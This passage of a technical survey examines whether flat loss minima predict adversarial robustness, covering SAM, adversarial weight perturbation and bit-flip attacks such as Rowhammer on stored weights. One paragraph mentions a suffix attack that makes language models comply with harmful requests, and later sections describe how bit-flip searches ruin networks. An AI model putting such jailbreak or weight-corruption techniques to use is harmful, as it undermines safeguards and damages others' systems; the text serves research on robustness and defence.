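Convolutional networks, which most of these experiments used, pose a further difficulty. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so changing them shifts the output everywhere in a related way and cannot in general reproduce an arbitrary $\delta$.

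Earlier layers may amplify an input change before it reaches a deeper layer. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from the same exchange of weight and input changes in a linear model, but warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks. They apply it to the last layer of weights and include a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change. Their analysis guarantees robustness only in a neighbourhood of each example.

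Even such a local guarantee can fail if it relies on the average gradient being zero. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a robustness certificate based on flatness in the last layer. At one global minimum of the training loss, the certificate's formula underestimates a rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. The formula leaves out the gradients of individual examples, which can be nonzero at a minimum even though their average is zero. Opazo derives a corrected version that is valid everywhere.

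### A toy model with robust and non-robust features

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, which are properties of the input that a small perturbation cannot change. They prove this for a simple classification problem adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of features:

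- One robust feature $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- $n$ non-robust features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean $cy$ and variance 1, where $c$ is small.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The non-robust features are equally informative, so they get equal weights, which we can set to 1. The remaining weight $w_1$ then measures how much the classifier relies on the robust feature. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

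$$p\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{cn+w_1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+(1-p)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{cn-w_1}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

Ordinary training maximizes this accuracy, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_1^*=\frac{1}{2c}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ radius $\epsilon<c$, the attacker lowers the mean of every non-robust feature from $c$ to $c-\epsilon$. This increases the best weight by a factor of $c/(c-\epsilon)$. The proof does not perturb $x_1$ because a small change cannot flip its sign, although it would slightly alter the classifier's score.

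SAM instead maximizes the worst accuracy when $w_1$ may move by up to $\rho$. Accuracy falls more slowly above $w_1^*$ than below it, so the best choice is slightly above $w_1^*$. For small $\rho$, Zhang and colleagues estimate it as

$$w_1^{\text{SAM}}\approx w_1^*\big(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\big).$$

Both methods therefore increase reliance on the robust feature, but adversarial training does so much more. With $c=0.1$ and both radii at 0.05, adversarial training doubles $w_1$, while SAM multiplies it by about 1.0017. To double it, SAM would need a radius of about 1.2, which is too large for the small-radius approximation.

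The true effect is smaller still, because the proof loses a factor of $1/(2n)$ in an exponent. With the factor restored, the estimate becomes

$$w_1^{\text{SAM}}\approx w_1^*\Big(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\Big).$$

For $n=100$, $c=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, the model gives these results, with the robust accuracy measured at $\epsilon=0.05$:

| Training method | $w_1$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
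| Ordinary training | 10.99 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.05$ | 10.99 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Adversarial training, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 21.97 | 91.1% | 90.1% |

Without the approximation, SAM would need a radius of about 18, larger than $w_1^*$ itself, to double $w_1$. The two radii measure different things, so setting them equal has no special meaning. But no reasonable choice of $\rho$ makes SAM's effect in this model large enough to explain a rise in robust accuracy from 11% to 25%.

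In the model, SAM also perturbs only $w_1$, whereas it normally perturbs every weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not carry over directly to networks with several layers. The result establishes the direction of the effect in one simple case, so evidence that SAM changes which features a deep network uses has to come from experiments.

### Robust features or fewer blind spots

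Crawford and colleagues tested the features explanation and concluded it is wrong. They distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit non-robust features, which help predict the class but can change under a small perturbation. Others exploit irregular blind spots of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

To tell attacks on real features from attacks on blind spots, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. An attack on real features should also change these companion networks' outputs, while an attack on a blind spot should not. Their score is the distance between the companions' average output on the original image and on the perturbed one, divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the companions' output about as much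 as switching to an image of the other class would, and a score near 0 indicates a blind spot.

A separate check used attacks designed not to fool the companions. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned only 4.5% of images from ordinary attacks to their original class, but about 86% of images from these attacks. In plots of the loss around such images, the wrong class occupied a narrow region of low loss.

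SAM mainly removed bugs. At a radius of 1/255, 51.4% of the successful attacks on the SGD network scored below 0.05, compared with 9.2% for SAM. If we count every misclassified image as a successful attack, these bugs fell from about 17% of the test images to 2%, while other successful attacks rose from 16% to 19%, so the whole gain in robust accuracy came from having fewer bugs.

Crawford and colleagues then measured how large a perturbation must be to change the features. They computed attacks from the companions' gradients and recorded the smallest one that fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_\infty$ size of these attacks was 0.013, or about 3/255, for both SGD and SAM, and 0.051, or about 13/255, for adversarial training. On SVHN, fooling the SAM network took slightly smaller perturbations than fooling the SGD network. If SAM taught networks more robust features,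 fooling them should have taken larger perturbations than fooling SGD networks.

This explanation fits the accuracy figures better than the toy model does. Bugs account for many successful attacks at small radii but almost none at 8/255, where attacks can change real features in nearly every image. Removing bugs would then help only at small radii. It need not reduce clean accuracy, because the network would keep using the same informative but fragile features.

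One weakness of this comparison is that the companions of the SAM network were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, more attacks on the SAM network will also fool its companions, and the scores will rise even if the attacks exploit the same weaknesses as before. Attacks computed from the companions would also become more effective, which could hide a real improvement in the features. Testing both networks against the same set of companions would help rule out both effects.

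## Whether flat minima predict adversarial robustness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) flattens the loss on unmodified images, but the robustness it adds disappears at the attack radii researchers usually test. Flatness of the robust loss, which is the loss on the worst perturbation of each image, predicts robustness better. Adversarially trained networks with a flat robust loss lose less robustness between training and test images, though they are not always the most robust on test images.

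Discussions of flatness and robustness often run together three claims:

- A network with a flat clean loss (the ordinary loss on unmodified images) has high robust accuracy.
- A network with a flat robust loss has a small robust generalization gap.
- A network with a flat robust loss has high robust accuracy on test images.

A network can have a small gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy and still have low robust test accuracy, if its robust training accuracy is also low. For example, a network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class has no gap and is right 10% of the time.

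### The factor that input and weight gradients share

The usual reason for expecting robustness from a flat clean loss comes from the first layer. Let $W$ be that layer's weight matrix, $f$ the network's single output, and $u$ the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $Wx$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W f=u\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_x f=W^\top u .$$

The weight gradient has norm $\lVert u\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2$, and the input gradient has norm at most $\lVert W\rVert_2\lVert u\rVert_2$. Eliminating $\lVert u\rVert_2$, we find that the input gradient is at most $\lVert W\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2$ times as long as the weight gradient. Chen and colleagues trace this inequality to earlier work.

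Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this into a statement about flatness. They assume a squared loss, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ averaged over the training examples, and weights that fit every example exactly. The Hessian $H$ is then the average of $\nabla_w f\,\nabla_w f^\top$, because its other part is multiplied by the fitting errors, which are zero. Its trace is the average squared length of the weight gradient, so

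$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_x f(x_i)\rVert_2^2\ \le\ \frac{\lVert W\rVert_2^2}{\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert_2^2}\ \operatorname{tr}(H).$$

In a network with one linear layer, $W=(2,-1)$, and one training example, $x=(3,4)$ with target 2, the trace is 25. The bound and the squared input gradient are both 5, so the bound is exact. Adding a second layer that multiplies the output by 1 raises the trace to 29 and the bound to 5.8. Doubling $W$ and halving the second layer's weight then leaves the function unchanged and lowers the trace to 22.25, but raises the bound to 17.8. The rescaled minimum is flatter but has a weaker guarantee, because the bound also depends on the size of $W$.

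The inequality limits the average slope at the training images. With 50,000 images, the input gradient at a single image could still be 224 times the root-mean-square value. The inequality also limits the slope only at each image, while an attack moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ and may reach a steeper region. Ma and Ying extend the result to a neighbourhood of each training point, but they have to assume the weight gradient does not grow too much near the solution. Since the inequality gives only an upper limit, a sharp minimum can have small input gradients too.

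Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, using various learning rates and batch sizes. The input and weight gradients were strongly correlated, and both were small after training with large learning rates and small batches. These results support a link between the two gradients, but they don't measure accuracy under attack.

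### Confident errors in flat regions

Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which can become flat simply because the network is confident. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, and let $\phi$ be the input to the last layer. For one image, the trace of the Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights is

$$\lVert\phi\rVert_2^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

Relative sharpness, $\kappa$, is this trace multiplied by the squared norm of the last layer's weights. The formula doesn't include the correct label. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, and 0.002 when it gives one class a probability of 99.9%, whether or not that class is correct.

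In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured relative sharpness at every step of an adversarial attack. They attacked four kinds of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. Sharpness peaks at the boundary between two classes, where the network is least certain. Beyond the boundary, the network confidently misclassifies the attacked images, and the loss is very flat in the weights.

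Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. The networks trained at 6/255 or more still had sharp loss at the attacked images after the attack, so in this test the more robust networks were sharper. An attack with 50 steps at 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too.

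They also tried an attack that appends text to a prompt to make a language model comply with a harmful request. On average, sharpness rose then fell for Vicuna but stayed comparatively high for Llama 2. In every model tested, some individual prompts reached flatter regions.

These measurements show that flatness at an input cannot be treated as a sign that the network has classified it correctly. They do not refute the claim about the clean loss, because that claim compares different networks and the measurements compare different inputs to the same network.

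In a 2025 paper (ICLR 2026), Walter and colleagues changed a network's flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant between 0.25 and 50. They tracked the loss during a weak attack with an $L_2$ radius of 0.025, or about 6/255. With large constants, the loss barely changed for most of the attack and then rose abruptly. This rise came at a greater distance from images where the loss had been flatter at the start. They conclude that flatness gives local robustness, meaning that the loss rises only slightly near each image.

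This kind of flattening does not improve robust accuracy because, apart from any bias term, it only multiplies all the class scores by the same number. Suppose two classes have scores 2 apart. Multiplying the weights by 5 makes the scores 10 apart and reduces relative sharpness by a factor of about 90, but the new network still misclassifies every adversarial example that the original network misclassified.

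The paper's theoretical guarantee has a similar limit. Assume that the earlier layers move $\phi$ at most $K$ times as far as the input moves, and that $\phi$ has length at least $r$. For an input perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$, the rise in loss is at most

$$\frac{K^2\epsilon^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+C\epsilon^3,$$

where $C$ depends on the network's size and smoothness but not on $\kappa$. Even at $\kappa=0$ the cubic term remains, so making the loss flatter can enlarge the guaranteed radius only up to a point. The bound also treats each example's own gradient as zero at the minimum, the kind of omission for which Opazo found a counterexample.

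### The robust loss along random directions

Wu and colleagues, who developed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), measured the flatness of the robust loss instead. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, they draw a random direction $d$ in weight space and plot

$$R(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(w+t\,d;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

for a range of step sizes $t$. They first rescale $d$ so that its part for each convolutional filter has the same norm as that filter's weights. At $t=0.1$, every filter therefore moves by 10% of its own size.

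At each value of $t$, Wu and colleagues ran a new PGD attack on the network with weights $w+t\,d$. Two earlier groups reused adversarial images made for the original weights $w$ and did not find the expected link between flatness and robust generalization. Those images are no longer the worst ones once the weights change, so reusing them underestimates the robust loss away from $w$ and makes the surface look too flat. Wu and colleagues repeated their measurement with ten random directions and obtained similar curves.

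"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" tracks a PreAct ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Up to epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was small, and the robust loss was flat with respect to the weights. Afterwards the gap widened and the loss became sharper. The paper reports the same pattern with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with $L_2$ attacks, and with other learning-rate schedules.

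Across training methods, too, a smaller gap went with a flatter robust loss. TRADES, MART, robust self-training and early stopping all had a smaller gap and a flatter loss than plain adversarial training.

The learning rate confounds the epoch-by-epoch evidence. It fell to a tenth of its value at epoch 100, just before the gap began to widen, and a lower learning rate can itself lead to sharper minima. The alternatives tested included a cosine schedule, which avoids the sudden drop but also ends with a low learning rate.

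AWP provides better evidence because it changes flatness deliberately and narrows the gap more as the weight perturbation grows. It could still work through something other than flatness, but chance or a shared cause such as the learning rate is a less plausible explanation when the effect grows with the perturbation.

### Early stopping: the flattest loss, but not the best accuracy

Early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between robust training and test accuracy of the methods compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that a flat robust loss helps test accuracy only if the network has also learned to classify the adversarial training images well, which the early-stopped network had not.

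Wu and colleagues judged flatness by looking at plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with two numbers. Write $R(w)$ for the robust loss at weights $w$. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise under random weight perturbations, and worst-case sharpness is the largest rise:

$$\mathbb E_v\big[R(w+v)\big]-R(w),\qquad \max_v R(w+v)-R(w).$$

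As in AWP, the perturbation to each layer's weights is limited to a fraction $\gamma$ of their size. They used $\gamma=0.5$ for random perturbations and $\gamma=0.00075$ for worst-case ones, because even a tiny step in the worst direction raises the loss sharply. For the random measure, they ran a new attack on the images after each weight change. For the worst-case measure, they adjusted the images and weights together over 20 steps, with 10 restarts.

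"Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima" compares sharpness with robust test loss in ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, using 19 methods and many hyperparameter settings, and in published networks from RobustBench. Average-case sharpness of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.54 for worst-case sharpness and 0.27 for average-case sharpness of the clean loss.

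The table gives some of their results. Robust accuracies are in percent, and the test figures are for AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The last column is for the same method with early stopping.

| Method | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust, training | Robust, test | Robust, test, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
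| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 56.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 70.0 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 84.2 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 53.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 94.4 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 92.0 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 89.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 |

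Flatness predicts the robust generalization gap better than it predicts robust accuracy. Across all 19 methods, the rank correlation of average-case sharpness is 0.87 with the gap and 0.72 with robust test error. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, gave the lowest average-case sharpness but ranked only tenth in robust accuracy. The network trained with SiLU, a smooth activation function, had the highest sharpness but was more robust than the one from plain adversarial training.

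The last column further weakens the case for a link between sharpness and robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training. The best group averaged 45.7% and the worst 39.0%, and the worst group was about three times as sharp as the best. With early stopping, the same two groups averaged 46.4% and 45.6%. Sharpness at the end of training thus mostly reflects how much robustness a network has lost through overfitting, and only weakly indicates how robust it was at its best.

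The worst-case measure is less reliable. Retraining the plain network lowered its worst-case sharpness from 6.5 to 5.1. AWP, which trains against worst-case weight perturbations, ranks only eighth of the 19 on this measure, although its sharpness is well below that of plain adversarial training. The weaker correlation may therefore be partly due to measurement noise.

### Rescaling, confidence and underfitting

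Stutz and colleagues tested the rescaling objection to flatness measures on their plain network. Halving the convolutional weights raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505, but neither change affected robustness.

Their own measures did not change, because the allowed perturbations scale with each layer's weights. Wu and colleagues scale perturbations in the same way for each filter. The objection therefore applies to raw Hessian eigenvalues and to perturbation balls of fixed radius, but much less to the main evidence about the robust loss.

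Confidence is a more serious problem because it can affect both robust loss and sharpness. On CIFAR-10, a network that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln10\approx2.3$. Robust test loss after overfitting can reach about 4, because the network is confidently wrong on many attacked images. Making these predictions less confident lowers the loss without correcting them. It can also reduce the change in loss when the weights move, so robust loss and sharpness may fall together while accuracy stays the same.

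Label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability for the wrong classes, fits this explanation. It nearly halved average-case sharpness, from 1.21 to 0.65, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points, about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 test images. This is a reason to give the 0.85 correlation with robust loss less weight than the weaker correlation with robust error. Stutz and colleagues also measured sharpness on test images, so both quantities come from the same loss. Sharpness on training images still predicted robust test loss, though less closely.

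Underfitting is the other likely confounder. The six methods with an average-case sharpness of 0.35 or less reached 54% to 70% robust accuracy on training images, while the six with sharpness above 1 reached 89% to 97%. Most of the flat networks never fitted the adversarial training images closely, which could explain both their flatness and their smaller gap.

### Flatness and ordinary accuracy

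If flatness helped in general, it should also predict accuracy on unmodified images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found little support for it. They used the adaptive sharpness of Kwon and colleagues, which does not change when layers are rescaled. They adapted Auto-PGD, an attack Croce and Hein had designed for inputs, to find the worst weight perturbation.

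Adaptive sharpness still depends on confidence. For a linear classifier that makes no training errors, multiplying the weights by a large constant sends both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the class scores for each example by their standard deviation. They then compared sharpness with test error in several groups of models:

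- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Without rescaled scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, sharpness did not identify the ones with the lowest ImageNet error. On unusual images such as sketches, the sharper versions were consistently more accurate.
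- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

The CLIP result probably comes from the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate leads to sharper minima, but it also preserves more of what the model learned from its much larger original dataset, which helps on unusual images. A high learning rate produces flatter minima both when training a ResNet from scratch and when fine-tuning CLIP, but it helps the ResNet and harms CLIP.

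They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ResNets and vision transformers that had at most 1% training error, so the networks differed little in how well they fit the training data. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was weak, at 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For transformers, it reached −0.68 when the scores were not rescaled.

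No single sharpness measure predicts generalization on all data, as a diagonal linear network illustrates. With suitably scaled perturbations, the network's average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of these values. The coefficients $(1,0,0)$ score 1 on both measures, while $(0.4,0.4,0.4)$ scores 1.2 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Average-case sharpness is therefore lower for the sparse solution, and worst-case sharpness is lower for the even one. Which solution generalizes better depends on whether few or many inputs matter.

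These results concern clean accuracy, so they do not contradict the correlations that Stutz and colleagues found between flatness and robust loss. Flatness may correlate better with robust loss partly because the gap between training and test performance is larger there. According to Wu and colleagues, the accuracy gap is below 10 points in ordinary training, while the robust gap can exceed 40, so even a rough measure may detect differences in it. But Stutz and colleagues compared mostly ResNet-18 networks on one dataset, and flatness had also looked promising for clean accuracy in that kind of setting.

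### How well each claim holds up

A flat clean loss does not reliably lead to robust accuracy. Increasing a network's confidence can flatten its clean loss without removing any adversarial examples. The first-layer inequality gives some reason to expect smaller input gradients at flat minima, and SAM's gains at tiny radii are consistent with that expectation, but neither supports a prediction at a radius of 8/255.

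There is good evidence that convolutional networks with a flatter robust loss have a smaller robust generalization gap on small images. This correlation holds across epochs, training methods and scale-invariant measures of flatness. AWP provides some evidence that flattening the loss shrinks the gap, but the evidence for causation is weaker because nearly everything that flattens the robust loss also makes the network fit its training images less closely.

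A flat robust loss brings high robust test accuracy only under a condition on training accuracy. Among networks trained long past their best epoch, the flatter ones are usually more robust. When training stops at the best epoch, robust accuracy on held-out images is a more direct guide to robustness than flatness is. A better test of whether flatness adds any information about robustness would compare networks with equal robust training accuracy and class scores on a common scale.

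## Bit flips: real attacks on stored weights and training against them

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) train a network to withstand small changes to many weights at once. An attacker who flips bits in a computer's memory can instead change a few weights by a large amount. In 2019, flipping thirteen bits reduced a standard image network to random guessing, and in 2025 a single flip was enough to ruin each of several language models. Training can make image networks much harder to damage, but the defences with the best test results change how a network stores and spreads its weights. There is little evidence on whether a flat loss adds further protection.

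### How a stored weight can change

Developers often quantize a trained network, which means rounding each weight to an integer multiple of a fixed scale and storing only the integer. The usual 8-bit format is two's complement, in which the seven lower bits represent 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, called the sign bit, represents −128. At a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.05 becomes the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary.

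| Bit flipped | Stored integer | Weight | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lowest, worth 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fourth, worth 8 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Seventh, worth 64 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sign bit, worth −128 | −123 | −1.23 | 1.28 |

SAM's usual radius of 0.05 limits the length of the whole perturbation. Flipping any one of a weight's three lowest bits stays within that limit, but flipping its sign bit moves the weight by about 26 times the radius.

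Some flips are accidental. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studies chips that run their memory at low voltage to save energy. The share of bits that flip rises exponentially as the voltage falls.

Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory. The cells of a memory chip are so close together that accessing one row very frequently can disturb neighbouring rows. A program can therefore corrupt data that it has no permission to change, including another customer's data on the same cloud machine. Only some cells are susceptible, so a real attacker cannot flip every bit. Many simulated attacks allow any bit to be flipped, which makes the simulated attacker somewhat too strong.

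### A budget of flipped bits

The uncertainty set is now a number of flips. Let $q$ be the stored integers, $w(q)$ the weights they represent and $B$ the number of bits that the attacker may flip. The worst case is

$$\max_{q'}\ L\big(w(q')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_H(q,q')\le B ,$$

where the Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the bits in which $q$ and $q'$ differ. Like the input radius $\epsilon$, the budget describes an attacker's means. (An attacker who can retrain the weights has no such limit.)

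The set is finite but far too large to search completely. There are about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 bits from the 93.5 million in an 8-bit ResNet-18. The set also changes with the weights, because a bit's current value determines which way it can flip. Flipping the bit worth 4 turns a stored 3 into 7 but a stored 4 into 0. Danskin's theorem requires a fixed set, so it does not apply in its plain form.

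### How a search finds damaging bits

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the first search for such bits in quantized networks. The search uses the same linear approximation as SAM. If a flip changes weight $i$ by $\Delta_i$ and the loss has slope $g_i$ along that weight, the loss rises by about $g_i\Delta_i$. With a slope of −0.5, flipping the sign bit in the example would raise the loss by about 0.64, while flipping the lowest bit would raise it by about 0.005.

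The linear estimate can be badly wrong over a distance of 1.28, so the search uses gradients only to pick candidate flips. It then measures the actual loss for each candidate, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats the process on the modified network. The attacker needs the weights and a small sample of images, but not the training data.

The table gives the results on ImageNet with 8-bit weights. The flips are medians of five runs, and guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

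| Network | Bits of weight storage | Accuracy before | Flips to get below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

By contrast, 100 random flips in the ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one point. One bit in eight is a sign bit, so about 12 of those flips would have been sign flips, nearly as many as the 13 flips the attack used in total. Large changes therefore ruin the network only if they hit the right weights. Similarly, the effect of a small continuous change around a sharp minimum depends on its direction, because only a few directions are steep.

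The damage also depends on where in the network the flips occur. In a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 20 chosen flips in the first convolutional layer cut accuracy to 10.1%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers. They add that this may not hold for every architecture, and in ResNets the damaging bits were spread more evenly.

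Bit-flip attacks reduce accuracy only to the level of guessing, whereas attacks on inputs can reduce it to zero. All images share the same damaged weights, so the attacker cannot tailor an error to each one. Stutz and colleagues observed that the attacked network ends up predicting the same class for every image.

### Single flips in floating-point weights

Networks that store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers are easier to damage. Such a number has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and the exponent sets its order of magnitude. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns the weight 0.15625, which is $1.25\times2^{-3}$, into $1.25\times2^{125}$, or about $5\times10^{37}$.

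In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested single bit flips in 19 image networks. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In most of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most networks also had at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

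The activation function explains why the share is about half. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, its unit's output usually becomes enormous too and swamps everything else in the network. When a flip makes a negative weight enormous, the output usually becomes hugely negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. In a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 50% of the weights were vulnerable with the ReLU, compared with 99% with an activation that lets negative values through.

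This also suggests simple remedies. Capping every unit's output at 6 reduced the share of vulnerable weights in an AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Using quantized or binary weights, which cannot become enormous, reduced it from 50% to 1–2% on MNIST. Hong and colleagues warn that such measures cannot stop practical attacks in general. In a network with tens of thousands of weights, an attacker can still choose from hundreds even if only 1% are vulnerable.

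They also simulated a Rowhammer attack on a shared cloud machine. The attacker could cause accuracy losses of up to 99% without knowing anything about the network or controlling where the flips landed. Random flips are thus mostly harmless in 8-bit networks but can severely reduce accuracy in floating-point ones.

### Rounding and clipping

Stutz and colleagues built their defence in stages, mainly for a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, or 44 million bits. They measured the network's error with no bits flipped, and then with a given share of all bits flipped at random.

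The first stage changes only the quantization. Giving each layer its own scale, instead of using one for the whole network, cut the error at 0.5% flipped bits from 90.7% to 24.8%. Layers with small weights get a small scale, so each flip changes a weight by less. Fitting the range to each layer's smallest and largest weights, storing unsigned integers, and rounding to the nearest integer instead of rounding down lowered the error further to 11.3%. The clean error stayed between 4.3% and 4.6% throughout, so networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they tolerate flips.

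The second stage is weight clipping, which keeps every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ during training. Dividing all weights by ten reduces the scale they need, but it also divides the useful signal by ten, so the relative damage stays the same. A smaller scale alone therefore can't explain any benefit from clipping. This is another form of the rescaling problem that affects fixed-radius sharpness.

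The benefit comes from combining clipping with cross-entropy loss. The loss rewards confident predictions, which need large differences between the class scores. Clipping keeps each weight small, so the network has to build these differences from many small contributions. Suppose a score of 1 comes from a single weight of 1 on an input of 1. If the weights range over ±1, flipping the top bit shifts that weight by about 1 and can remove the whole score. If the score instead comes from ten weights of 0.1, with a range of ±0.1, flipping the top bit of one weight removes about a tenth of the score.

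Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, using a target of 0.9 for the correct class. Training the network to be less confident should reduce the need to spread the weights. As expected, with clipping at 0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, label smoothing raised the error from 13.1% to 29.4%.

Clipping too hard lowers clean accuracy. At $w_{\max}=0.05$, the clean error was 5.4% and the error at 1% flipped bits was 7.2%. At 0.025, the network could no longer make confident predictions, and the errors rose to 7.1% and 8.2%. Setting a separate limit for each layer worked better, because the size of the weights varies widely between layers.

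### Training under random bit errors

The third stage flips random bits during training. Each update computes one gradient with the intact weights and another with the damaged ones, then applies both to the intact weights. Like SAM, the method treats the perturbation as a constant. The flips begin only after the loss falls below a threshold, because early flips can prevent the network from learning.

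The table gives error rates in percent for 8-bit weights. Random training used a flip rate of 1%, and every row includes the improved quantization.

| | Clean | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 4.3 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Clipping at 0.1, random training | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Clipping per layer | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
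| Clipping per layer, random training | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

The last version raises the clean error by 0.3 points and has an error of 6.4% after 440,000 random flips. Most of the improvement comes from clipping. Stutz and colleagues estimate that a chip could save about 20% in energy by running its memory at a lower voltage, with less than 0.8 points of extra error.

Drawing new flips at every update is essential. They also trained a network on one fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits, as earlier researchers had done for particular chips. Its error was 7.9% under that pattern but 14.1% when only some of the same flips occurred. A clipped version had an error of 7.4% under the pattern it was trained on and 61.6% under random flips at the same rate. These networks overfitted to one perturbation, much as FGSM-trained networks overfit to a one-step attack.

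Tolerance of damaged weights did not carry over to damaged inputs. When 0.5% of the bits in the input images were flipped, the error was 22.8% with per-layer clipping alone and 22.4% with training on random bit flips in the weights. Adding flipped input bits to the training lowered it to 9.1%, with a clean error of 5.5%. SAM's small gains against adversarial inputs are therefore no reason to expect that robustness to one kind of change generally brings robustness to the other, at least for changes of this size.

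### Training under adversarial bit errors

Rakin and colleagues had already tried adversarial training as a defence. They trained on a mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after flipping one chosen bit per batch, but this did not help. They argue that among 93 million bits, some will always remain vulnerable, however many flips the network has learned to tolerate.

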